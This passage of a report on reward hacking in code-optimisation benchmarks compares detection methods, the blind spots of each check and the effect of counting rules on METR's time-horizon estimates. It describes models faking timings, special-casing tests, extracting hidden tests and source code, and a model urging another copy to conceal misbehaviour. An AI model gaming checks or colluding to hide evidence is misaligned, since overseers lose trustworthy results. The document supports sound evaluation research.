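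The hacking rate falls as the required speed-up rises, and at the 95% threshold it is between 1% and 5%. Faked GPU timings show the reverse pattern, since the fake is usually the fastest program. Many of the GSO hacks were crude tricks that gained some speed but couldn't match an expert across varied workloads. A training reward given for any speed-up would therefore be exposed to many more of them than a leaderboard with a strict threshold.

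Even so, penalising detected hacks changed the rankings considerably. o3 fell from second place to sixth, Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from ninth to thirteenth. These figures are for 2025 models. The adjustment is also missing from some places where the results appear. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* dataset records only whether an attempt met the speed target and passed the tests, so a hack that did both appears there as a success.

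Some of the verdicts are debatable. The original code checked that all the row numbers in a list were consecutive, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's version checked only three of them. It passed the tests but would return the wrong rows for a list such as 0, 1, 2, 7, 4. A careless programmer could make the same mistake without thinking about the tests. GPT-5 stored the exponential of every 16-bit number in a table, which gives correct answers for those inputs. Shetty and Jain count this as gaming because it speeds up only a case that some tests use and discards other features of the function. It could equally be called a poor but partly useful optimisation.

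### How the counting rule changes a result

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on general software tasks, rather than on requests for faster code. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating.

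| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model added code to intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The post gives no rate and doesn't separate out efficiency tasks, so it doesn't establish whether a request for speed makes this model cheat more.

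METR usually counts cheating as failure, which measures how often the model does the job as asked. This may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

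METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate measured in one audit may not hold for the same model under different instructions.

### What each kind of check misses

The audits used different methods, and each has its own blind spots.

| Method | Good at finding | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or more varied tests | Programs that work only on the visible cases | Correct outputs with false timings |
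| Checks while the program runs | Altered timers, hidden work, cached outputs | Tricks that nobody anticipated |
| Hardware limit | Impossible speeds | Fakes with believable times |
| A language model that reads the code | Unfamiliar tricks, code that copies the reference | Code it can't read, subtle errors |
| Formal verification | Memory and thread errors on untested inputs | Safe programs that compute the wrong thing |

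Hidden tests are the most direct remedy when a program fits the visible cases too closely. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, optimising agents see one set of tasks and the researchers judge their code on another. Random inputs alone are a weaker test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a program that passed KernelBench although its threads could read one another's results too early. The paper adds that the benchmark's random inputs don't cover other array shapes or memory layouts.

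Auditors can only check code by reading it if the code is readable. Lin and colleagues saw some submissions that contained compiled machine code disguised as text. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs on a different type of AI processor, allows manual review of such submissions.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover untested inputs. In *KernelArmor*, Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with a proof tool to check whether CUDA programs access memory safely and whether their threads interfere with each other. Of 64 programs for SOL-ExecBench problems, the system proved 11 safe, reported potential bugs in 39 and was inconclusive on 14.

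These 39 show how much a benchmark's tests leave unchecked, but they are not cases of reward hacking. Most of the bugs found across the whole study were integer overflows or memory-alignment errors, and many appear only with unusual inputs. One image-processing program, for example, goes wrong only with more than 65,536 images of 32,768 channels each. The proof, in turn, does not check whether the output is correct, so a program that safely returns all zeros would pass it.

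Chatterjee and colleagues also tested the proof as a stricter correctness gate. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 optimised 11 KernelBench programs, with seven runs per program. The gate raised the number of runs that ended with a provably safe program from 12 to all 77, while the average speed-up was only 1% lower. Discarding unproven programs from the runs without the gate would have left only 31 runs with any program, and some of those programs were slow early versions. The gate worked better because the agent learned why the system had rejected its code and could repair it. However, the median check took 12 minutes, which would be slow for a training run with thousands of attempts.

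### Why the true rate is unknown

A count of rejected programs includes false alarms and leaves out every hack that the checks missed. If the checks catch a share h of hacks and wrongly flag a share f of honest programs, then

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (h − f)

The table applies this to the 14.5% of submissions that SOL-ExecBench rejected.

| Share of hacks caught | No false alarms | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
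|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16% | 11% | 6% |
| 70% | 21% | 15% | 8% |
| 50% | 29% | 21% | 11% |

Lin and colleagues publish neither h nor f, so their count is compatible with anything in this table. The GSO detector has a similar gap. Shetty and Jain tuned it by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand, which helps remove false alarms but gives little information about hacks the detector missed. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. Repeated votes reduce its random errors but can't correct a mistake it makes every time.

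Sakana AI's follow-up paper gives some evidence of how accurate such judges are. Lange and colleagues tuned three language-model checkers to spot different kinds of programming error. The checkers were right 73% to 82% of the time on sets of 30 programs, half of them faulty. Suppose a judge caught 80% of hacks and wrongly flagged 20% of legitimate programs. If 14.5% of submissions were hacks, it would flag 29% of all submissions, and six in ten of those flags would be false.

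Two audits of identical programs can also produce different hack rates if they use different judges or thresholds. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) has model judges score attempts from 0 to 10 and sets the threshold separately for each judge and environment, so that the judge flags about 5% of honest attempts. With that setting, a judge would report a hack rate of about 5% even for a model that never hacked.

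Comparisons over time are also difficult because newer models may be better at hiding what they do. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so easy to see, and says it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it.
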